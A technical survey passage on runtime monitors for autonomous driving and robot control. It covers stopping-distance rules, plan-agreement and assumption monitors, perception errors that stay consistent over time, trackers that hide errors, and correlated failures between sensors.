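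A shield also needs memory to enforce rules with a time limit. For "steer right within 0.3 seconds", it has to track how long the car has been drifting. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore chooses the allowed actions from both the observed state and the state of a monitor that records the relevant history. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies a similar idea to traffic laws written in STL, such as a requirement to start moving within a fixed time after a light turns green. Adding the monitor state turns the rule into "never enter the violation state", and the software can then estimate the probability of a violation before it happens.

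A shield suits the rule about behaviour because a particular action, such as steering further left, would break it. Disagreement between plans or a failed assumption does not show which action is wrong, so switching to the fallback makes more sense in those cases.

### How early the rule must fire

Either response takes time. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, and it then slows down at 6 m/s². Before it stops, it covers

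10 × 0.3 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 8.3 = 11.3 metres

The rule must therefore fire at least 11.3 metres before a stationary obstacle. For any speed v and distance d to the obstacle, it becomes

□ ( d > 0.3 v + v² / 12 )

and its robustness is the number of metres to spare. The simple rule "gap > 5 metres" would fire far too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s.

| Speed | Delay 0.3 s, braking 6 m/s² | Delay 0.8 s, braking 6 m/s² | Delay 0.3 s, braking 3 m/s² |
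|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 16.3 m | 19.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 39.3 m | 49.3 m | 72.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 84.0 m | 99.0 m | 159.0 m |

The 0.8-second delay applies if the monitor has to wait for five more frames at 10 frames per second. The last column could represent a slippery road or a filter that brakes only partially. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that monitors the stopping margin. When the margin falls below a threshold, the filter mixes the policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio. If the mixture brakes less than the calculation assumes, the threshold is too low.

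Small errors in distance have large effects. If the rule fires two metres late, the car reaches the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, almost half its original speed.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends this reasoning from stopping distances to whole formulas. Its filter calculates whether any future actions could still satisfy the formula, and overrides the policy only if the proposed action would make that impossible. This restricts the policy as little as possible, but the filter intervenes at the last moment, so engineers must build any margin for slow brakes or distance errors into the formula.

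### Measuring whether successive plans agree

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested plan agreement on robots controlled by diffusion policies. These networks generate each plan from random noise, so the same image can lead to one plan that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right, and both can be fine. A rule that compares two single plans, such as D ≤ 3, would then cause false alarms. Their detector, STAC, samples many plans at each step and measures how much the distribution has changed over the steps that successive plans share.

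STAC adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. "Always D ≤ 3" depends only on the worst step, so a controller whose plans differ by 2.5 degrees at every step would pass, while STAC's total would keep growing. However, a long successful run also builds up a high total. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run, which could reduce this problem for other failure scores too.

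Agia and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, using only successful runs. They aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of new successful runs under the same conditions. They had 50 calibration runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest total can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

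In "Close Box", two simulated robots close a box, and the team changed the box's size and proportions to provoke failures. In "Push Chair", a real robot pushes a chair. The second detector in the table is the vision-language model GPT-4o, which watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress.

| Task | Detector | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs without an alarm |
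|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box | STAC | 99% | 94% |
| Close Box | GPT-4o | 77% | 91% |
| Close Box | both | 100% | 87% |
| Push Chair | STAC | 80% | 90% |
| Push Chair | GPT-4o | 90% | 100% |
| Push Chair | both | 100% | 90% |

On Close Box, adding GPT-4o lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91% because it added more false alarms than correct detections. On Push Chair, which had only ten successful and ten failed runs, GPT-4o alone and the combination were each right on 19 of the 20, but the combination raised its alarms about three seconds earlier on average.

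Combining STAC with a vision-language model is much more useful when a policy fails while its planned actions stay consistent over time, for example by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce this behaviour, STAC alone caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model increased this to 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 140 metres. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent on diagnosis can cause the collision a monitor is meant to prevent. A slow verdict is acceptable for a robot arm that has stalled, but not for emergency braking. STAC needed about 15 seconds on average to detect failures with the unfamiliar boxes, because its running total takes time to build up.

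Comparing plans also requires them to overlap. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. According to *FailureSpot*, the VLA π0 plans 50 actions and replans after five, which leaves 45 to compare. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids STAC's extra sampling by comparing plans the policy has already generated. It also checks whether the network's internal features resemble those seen in training, and it needs no recordings of failures.

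### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove a neural controller safe under explicit assumptions, build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates. If the lane-keeping car is within the verified range of positions with probability 0.9 and its motion fits the engineers' model with probability 0.8, both assumptions hold with probability 0.72, provided they are independent.

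The tests used two simulated systems. One is a weak car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill within a time limit, and the other is an underwater vehicle that has to stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimates whether the state is in the range where verification succeeded, and another tests whether recent measurements fit the model of the system's motion. Some runs included a steeper hill or a stuck fin to break the assumptions. The table shows the AUROC of each monitor's predictions of whether the system would stay safe, where guessing gives 0.5.

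| Monitor | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State in the verified range | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion fits the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Combination learned from data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, although for the underwater vehicle it was only slightly better than the state monitor. The approach worked because a failed assumption usually meant danger. When the assumptions failed, the chance of a safe outcome was only 18% for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. If engineers can verify a controller only under very narrow conditions, the monitor will raise many alarms in safe situations.

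Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average gap between the monitor's confidence and the actual probability of safety. This limit is the sum of the monitor's calibration error and two terms for cases where the system is safe even though the model or the assumptions don't cover it. For the car, these two terms add up to at least 18% and the calibration error is about 9%, so the limit is at least 27%. The measured gap was 13%.

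An average can hide overconfidence, and in the worst confidence range the product was about 18 percentage points too confident for both systems. A more cautious calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where the motion monitor became even less cautious in predictions with at least 90% confidence. A vehicle would rely on these predictions to keep driving. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

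### Temporal logic for robot arms and driving policies

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh et al., 2026) uses STL both to control a robot arm and to monitor it. A vision-language model translates the instruction into a formula with constraints that apply throughout the task, such as keeping away from an object, and goals with time windows. The controller plans movements that satisfy the formula. If the robustness of a safety constraint falls too low, or a time window ends before the arm has reached its goal, the monitor prompts the vision-language model for a new plan. The monitor doesn't react to negative robustness values for unfinished goals, because a goal such as "the gripper is holding the cup" is always false before the grasp.

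In 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, the system completed 80% without violating any requirement. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) used without a formula, completed 14%, and a version of the team's planner without signal temporal logic completed 20%. The comparison with the planner is fairer because the system read exact object positions from the simulator, while a VLA works from images. Neither comparison isolates the monitor's effect, since the formula also guides the arm's movements.

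Another experiment comes closer to testing the monitor. The robot had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. The planner recovered in 11 of 20 trials when it received a log of recent images and robustness values, which showed that the drawer had stopped while still open. Without the log, it recovered in 4. The images may account for some of the improvement.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors driving VLAs that describe their reasoning, for example that they are following the car ahead, before they output a path. The monitor checks whether the path matches the description. Hand-written rules had an F1 score of only 0.38, while the best version given the path's position relative to the lanes scored 0.82. These scores cover cases in which the reasoning was reliable. Even in these cases, 2 of 9 unsafe paths matched their description, as did 5 of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes.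 A check for mismatches cannot find these paths. False alarms were also common.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) replaces a VLA's written instruction with a temporal-logic formula but, like Logic-VLA, still needs a separate monitor.

### Where statistical detectors do better

An engineer can write a formula only for failures they have anticipated, and the monitor needs quantities such as positions or speeds to evaluate the formula. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance, and it may not output any of these quantities. Statistical detectors that learn from earlier runs have a clear advantage in these cases.

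*Progress Probes P²* compares several failure detectors on 600 VLA runs, and those that use the network's internal features performed best overall. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* argues that these features contain signs of failure that the actions and camera images don't show. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also predicts the type of failure, which could help the robot choose a correction. At the same false-alarm rate, its early detection was up to 30% better than the strongest other learned detector's.

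These results compare learned detectors only with each other, so they don't show how a temporal formula would have performed on the same runs. A monitor can also combine formulas with learned features, as in Kapoor and colleagues' Embedding Temporal Logic.

Statistical detectors also have trouble with new situations. In the Close Box task, three detectors that measured the unfamiliarity of camera images raised a false alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. *VLA-Scope* (2026) instead uses the kind of unfamiliarity as one input, along with features of the robot's actions and the network's internal state. On unseen tasks, the latent-probing detector's stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in at most 86% of runs, compared with 21% for the alternatives. The stopping-distance rule needs no recalibration for a new task, as long as its inputs are correct.

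### When the monitor and the controller share an error

A monitor and the controller it checks often get their inputs from the same perception system. On the road, the lane-keeping monitor receives only the estimate ê, not the true position e. Suppose the camera network mistakes a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking and places the lane centre 0.9 metres too far left. The controller steers until ê is zero. The car is now over the line, but "|ê| ≤ 0.8" has a robustness of +0.8, the highest possible value.

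The other two rules don't help either. The plans agree because nothing prompts the controller to change course. The assumption that ê is accurate has failed, but a check on the car's motion doesn't detect the error because a constant offset doesn't change the sideways speed. In the braking example, overestimating the distance by two metres delays the alarm by two metres, which leads to the impact at 4.9 m/s. A separate network trained to estimate the quantities from images, as in Hoxha and colleagues' monitors, could misread the same seam.

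The simulated tests by Torshizi and colleagues avoided this problem by using exact positions. On the real robot arm, a camera-based perception module supplied the positions. Their system still completed more tasks without a violation than the version without STL, by up to 45 percentage points in one category. However, this comparison doesn't measure how often wrong positions misled the monitor.

Scarbro and colleagues' shield accounts for some perception errors by replacing the single state estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. If an aircraft may be either left of the taxiway's centre or on it, the shield can block a left turn but allow the aircraft to continue straight. If the aircraft may be at either edge, there may be no action the shield can allow, in which case a human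 has to take over or the aircraft has to stop. In a case study of aircraft taxiing, this shield could lower the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that used the single estimate. However, even if the set for each image has a 95% probability of containing the true state, one set in twenty misses it on average, which is one every two seconds at ten images per second.

The probability can also change when the controller does. Suppose the network misreads 1% of images from the lane centre and 20% of those from the edge. If 95% of the calibration images come from the centre, the average error rate is about 2%. A new controller that spends half its time near the edge raises the average to 10.5%, even with the same network. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore estimate a range for the error rates in each state separately.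 Their shield tracks every probability distribution over the vehicle's position that is consistent with these ranges and the earlier observations. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions.

The method works only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and rain or glare can push them outside. It also requires an exact model of the vehicle's motion and a finite list of states. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest of the four test systems, and the faster, sampling-based version has no guarantee. Persistent errors also cause problems because the shield counts each repeated reading as new evidence. If the network misreads the same seam in ten consecutive images, the shield gives more weight to the wrong position.

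Giving the monitor input from a different sensor addresses the shared error more directly. Bansal and colleagues note that redundant copies of learned software can share the same faults, so they recommend using different algorithms or sensors instead. Their own check for missed obstacles uses lidar. If lidar supplies the distance in the stopping rule, a camera error cannot delay the alarm, although the lidar may still miss an obstacle that the camera would have seen.

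## Perception errors that stay consistent over time

A camera network can consistently mistake a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking without breaking any rule about how its outputs should change over time. If correct perception of some other scene would produce the same outputs, no formula that checks only those outputs can detect the error. The monitor then needs other data, such as the vehicle's own motion, a map or a second sensor, and these help only if they don't contain the same error.

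### Two scenes with the same object stream

Suppose the road is empty in scene A and the detector correctly reports no objects. In scene B, a pedestrian stands on the road and the detector misses them in every frame. Both scenes produce the same object stream, a sequence of frames with no objects.

A monitor whose verdict is determined by this stream alone returns the same verdict in both scenes. No such monitor can be right in both, because an alarm would be false in scene A and the absence of an alarm would miss the failure in scene B.

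The proof makes no assumptions about how M works, so it applies to TQTL formulas, diagnostic graphs and neural networks. It also applies to monitors that return a verdict after every frame, because the two streams are identical at every frame. A monitor that makes random choices raises an alarm with the same probability in both scenes.

Waiting longer doesn't help either. Antonante and colleagues mention a related idea from discrete-event systems theory, where a system is diagnosable if a fault always becomes detectable after finitely many events. The missed pedestrian stays undetectable as long as the frames stay empty.

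The limit depends on what the monitor reads. A monitor that also reads lidar points or the detector's internal activations may be able to distinguish the two scenes even though their object lists are the same. But the same proof applies to any two scenes that also match in this additional data.

### A limit on detection and false-alarm rates

Usually, only some failures look like correct perception. Let P be the probability distribution of streams when perception is correct, Q the distribution when it contains an error, and A the set of streams that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference Q(A) − P(A) that any set of streams can achieve, so

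detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no streams in common. Take a simplified example with only two kinds of stream:

| | Steady stream | Flickering stream |
|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | 98% | 2% |
| Missed pedestrian | 70% | 30% |

The total variation distance is 0.28, which is the most that a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises an alarm for every flickering stream reaches this limit, detecting 30% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 2%. To detect 80%, it would also have to raise an alarm for five in seven steady streams, chosen at random, which would increase its false-alarm rate to 72%.

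A monitor's measured recall and false-alarm rate give a lower bound on the distance for real data. On a lidar detector's activations, *TRIM*'s monitor had a false-alarm rate of 50% at 80% recall, so the distance is at least 0.3, though a better monitor might show that it is larger. At 99% recall, every version of *TRIM*'s monitor raised false alarms on 92 to 95% of error-free frames.

### Four errors that can pass every rule

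If the detector misses a pedestrian, rules of the form "for every object" hold vacuously for that person. The detector may eventually find the pedestrian as the vehicle gets closer, so a monitor can raise an alarm unless new objects first appear far away, at the edge of the image or from behind another object. But if the detector first reports the pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the alarm comes too late to prevent a collision. Under the braking assumptions used for the stopping-distance rule, the car would still hit the pedestrian at 17 m/s.

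If a detector always labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, its output satisfies the rule that an object must keep its class. If Uber's software had classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle throughout, that rule would have raised no alarm. A rule that limits how fast a pedestrian can move can catch the error when the cyclist is riding fast, but not when the cyclist is waiting at a traffic light.

A phantom car that stays in one place looks like a parked car. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows a KITTI scene in which a lidar detector classifies a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle. The phantom disappears after a few frames, when the sensor's viewing angle changes. It might have lasted much longer if the recording vehicle had been standing still.

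Suppose a detector overestimates every distance by 10%, so it reports a parked car d metres away as 1.1 × d metres away. As the vehicle drives towards the car at 20 m/s, the true distance shrinks by 20 metres per second and the reported distance by 22. After subtracting the vehicle's own speed, the monitor calculates that the parked car is approaching at 2 m/s. The car's track is smooth and its boxes overlap from frame to frame, so the track satisfies the jump rule.

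With this error, every parked car, tree and signpost seems to approach the vehicle at 2 m/s, and at only 1 m/s once the vehicle slows to 10 m/s. A single car could really be rolling towards the vehicle at 2 m/s, but a rule about all stationary objects can detect this pattern while the vehicle is moving. If the vehicle also overestimates its own speed by 10%, the false motion disappears and the rule can no longer detect the error. A monitor would then need a known distance, for example between two landmarks on a map.

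At this speed, the stopping-distance rule should fire 39.3 metres before an obstacle. Because of the error, the reported distance is 39.3 metres when the true distance is only 35.8, so the rule fires too late and the car reaches the obstacle at 6.5 m/s.

| Error | Vehicle motion | Map | Another sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian never detected | only if the detector finds the person later | no | if it detects the person |
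| Cyclist always labeled as a pedestrian | if the cyclist is too fast for a pedestrian | no | if it can tell the classes apart |
| Stable ghost | if a new viewing angle removes it | if it stands where no car could be | if it doesn't report the ghost too |
| Distances 10% too long | while the vehicle moves at a known speed | at mapped landmarks | if it measures distance correctly |

Lasting position errors can also come from the sensor itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration faults as one of five categories of sensor fault and cites work on sensors shifting position because of vibration and heat. If a sensor is rotated by one degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears 0.9 metres too far to the side. When the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, stationary objects ahead seem to drift sideways at 0.35 m/s, which is easy to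 overlook in noisy data.

Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit with 94 routines that insert faults into camera, lidar and radar recordings. A fault can last for a chosen interval, and each frame carries a label that identifies the fault. Researchers could use the toolkit to test monitors on lasting faults, although the paper only shows examples of the altered data.

### How a tracker can hide an error

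A monitor that reads the tracker's output instead of the detector's may miss errors that were visible before tracking. Suppose a detector's box jumps 3 metres sideways and stays there, and a rule forbids jumps of more than 1 metre per frame. The detector's output breaks the rule, but if the tracker moves its own box a fifth of the way towards each new detection, the tracked box shifts by 0.6 metres in the first frame, 0.48 in the second and less in each later frame. After ten frames it is 2.7 metres from the right place and has not broken the rule.

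Many trackers also fill gaps in detection. When a detector loses a pedestrian, they keep reporting a position for a while, predicted from the pedestrian's earlier speed, so the monitor receives an unbroken track. If the pedestrian was walking at 1.5 m/s and stopped just after the last detection, the predicted box is 1.5 metres off after one second.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) measured how reliable such predictions are by giving seven trackers the same detections from JRDB, a dataset that a robot recorded among pedestrians on a university campus. After one second without a detection, SimpleTrack had kept the right identifier and a roughly correct position throughout that second in 45% of cases. The researchers' own tracker did so in 37%, and the other five in less than 1%. A version of the researchers' tracker that received the true identities and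 movements did so in 87%.

A tracker can fail this test by reporting a wrong position or by reporting nothing. Only a wrong position hides the failure from the monitor, and the percentages don't separate the two kinds of failure.

Filling gaps also delays alarms about lost objects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the track disappears does so half a second before the crash. A monitor that reads the detector's output could raise the alarm at the first miss, but it would also raise more false alarms.

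Tracking can also increase confidence in ghosts. In Motro and Ghosh's KITTI scene, the detector gives the false vehicle a confidence of only about 0.15. A standard tracker assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which makes repeated false detections in the same place very unlikely. In the paper's simplified calculation, four such detections raise the tracker's probability that the vehicle exists to 99.8%. But the detections have a common cause, so the last three add little evidence.

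The same assumption causes the opposite mistake for real objects. In another scene, a distant dark car disappears from the detections for three frames. If the tracker assumes independent errors and a miss rate of 5%, its estimate of the probability that the car exists falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist across frames, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

Motro and Ghosh therefore changed their tracker to follow suspected ghosts as well. They assumed that ghosts rarely move and rarely remain when the viewing angle changes. On ten KITTI scenes, this raised tracking accuracy from 81.4% to 86.6% with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6% to 74.7% with a weaker one. Allowing for lasting misses changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points with these detectors.

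### How long errors last

A detector's miss rate does not show how long its misses last. Two detectors can both miss an object in 5% of frames and behave very differently:

| | Independent misses | Lasting misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a miss continues in the next frame | 5% | 90% |
| Average length of a miss | 1.05 frames | 10 frames |
| Separate misses per 1,000 frames | about 48 | 5 |
| Chance of missing the object in ten given consecutive frames | 1 in 10 trillion | 1.9% |

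The first detector violates a rule against flicker far more often, although the second is more dangerous. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses this kind of two-state model to test how a simulated vehicle handles misses with average durations of up to ten seconds. These durations are test settings, so they don't show how long real detectors miss an object.

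*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from real recordings of errors that last even longer. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. On Argoverse 2, the detector BEVFusion produced no matching box for a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, during which the car would have had to brake at up to 2.4 m/s² to avoid a collision.

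The phantom may have been less consistent than it looks. Its reported distance and speed gave a time to collision of 3 to 7 seconds. If it stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds, its reported speed contradicted its positions, and a rule comparing the two could have raised an alarm.

Kaul and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their method, so the cases don't show how common such long errors are. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in their tests were not urgent, meaning that the braking or steering they would require fell below the team's thresholds.

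### Do failures flicker first?

A defender of temporal rules can accept the proof and still argue that most failures are visible at some point before they become dangerous. Detectors rarely fail completely from the first frame to the last, and even a brief inconsistency can trigger an alarm. The total variation distance that appears in the statistical limit would then be large.

Some perception errors are inconsistent over time. The labels in the Tempe crash changed repeatedly. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign. At 10 mph, the detector's confidence started high but then collapsed, and its output became inconsistent over time. A rule that checks for falling confidence would probably have caught this.

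*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) looks for misses when the detector loses a pedestrian after a series of successful detections. It predicts where the pedestrian's box should be, then uses optical flow, the movement of pixels between images, to judge whether the miss is credible. This can expose an error using images from the same camera, but only if the detector found the pedestrian before.

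Motro and Ghosh's explanation of lasting errors also partly supports the reply. They expect a detector to repeat its mistakes when it receives very similar inputs. A moving vehicle's view keeps changing, which can expose many errors, but the view hardly changes when the vehicle is waiting in traffic or following another car at a constant distance. In the 16-second miss on Argoverse 2, both vehicles slowed down and stopped.

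Other results count against the reply. Fixy found many real detector errors that the rules about flicker, brief appearances and overlapping boxes had missed. *TRIM* also gained little from using more frames. In a version that reads activations from three parts of the network, its false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell only from 83% with one frame to 77% with eight. TRIM doesn't check individual objects for flicker, though, so its result is only indirect evidence.

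A fair test would take all the dangerous errors in a labeled recording, including those that never triggered an alarm, and measure what share broke a rule early enough for the vehicle to stop. None of these studies measured that share. Examples of flickering failures can't replace this measurement, because failures that flicker are easier to find.

### When camera and lidar miss the same object

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes and checked which of the 187,544 labeled objects each one found. The fourth column below shows how many objects both detectors would miss if their errors were independent, calculated by multiplying the two miss rates.

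| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Distance explains part of the overlap, since both detectors miss distant objects more often. But even within each distance band, they miss the same object more often than independent detectors would. Visibility is another shared cause. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that all the camera and lidar detectors it tested did better on more visible objects.

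Comparing the two detectors raises an alarm only if exactly one of them misses an object. This check would catch half of the objects that at least one detector missed, and 82% of those within 10 metres. It is therefore most useful at close range, where errors are most urgent, but it would still miss almost one in five of these nearby objects.

These figures make perception look worse than it is on a vehicle that fuses its sensors. Cao and colleagues also counted an object as missed if a detector's box did not overlap it enough, even though a badly placed box can still make a vehicle brake. The study covers individual frames, so it does not show how long the shared misses lasted.

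### How correlation weakens redundancy

If two detectors each fail with probability p and their errors have the correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use this relationship to examine whether redundant networks can make a vehicle safe enough. Suppose each detector misses an object in one frame out of 1,000:

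| Correlation of errors | Frames per million in which both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures eleven times as common. The nuScenes results above imply a correlation of about 0.4 overall and 0.16 within 10 metres.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small neural networks that classify images. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for photographs of animals and machines. When they learned from separate images, it fell to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs. Changing the network's architecture or its starting values made hardly any difference.

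The two letter-recognition networks with different designs and separate training data each made mistakes on about 10% of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of the images, but the measured correlation implies over 6%. The networks are simple and the images are tiny, so these numbers don't carry over to cars. However, the results show that training two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent, probably because some images are difficult for both.

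Networks can also be trained to make different mistakes, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them views of the same object from different directions worked better, though their errors remained correlated. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as measuring the failure rate of the whole system directly, which removes much of the advantage of testing each detector separately.

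### Using the second sensor well

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors with different physical principles can reduce shared influences but not eliminate them. How the vehicle responds when its sensors disagree also matters.

*VaLID* (2024) uses camera detections to verify lidar detections on KITTI. This is useful because the lidar detector produced false positives at every confidence level, so raising the threshold would not have removed them all. But in Cao and colleagues' data, discarding every lidar detection without a matching camera detection would also remove 37% of the objects that the lidar detector had found correctly. A vehicle that reacts to detections from either sensor keeps those objects but also brakes for both sensors' false positives.

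A third perception channel can help if two fail together. *The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated faults that affected two channels at once. Collisions increased in designs with only those two channels, and adding a third clearly helped, even though it had limitations of its own.

More data can also make perception worse if the software models a sensor's errors incorrectly. Motro and Ghosh combined a camera detector with six of the 64 lidar beams in KITTI. The lidar measured distance well but repeatedly produced false detections from objects that were not vehicles. When the tracker treated these false detections as independent, its accuracy fell from 42.6% with the camera alone to 33.4% with both sensors. When it recorded where they occurred, accuracy rose to 46.5%.
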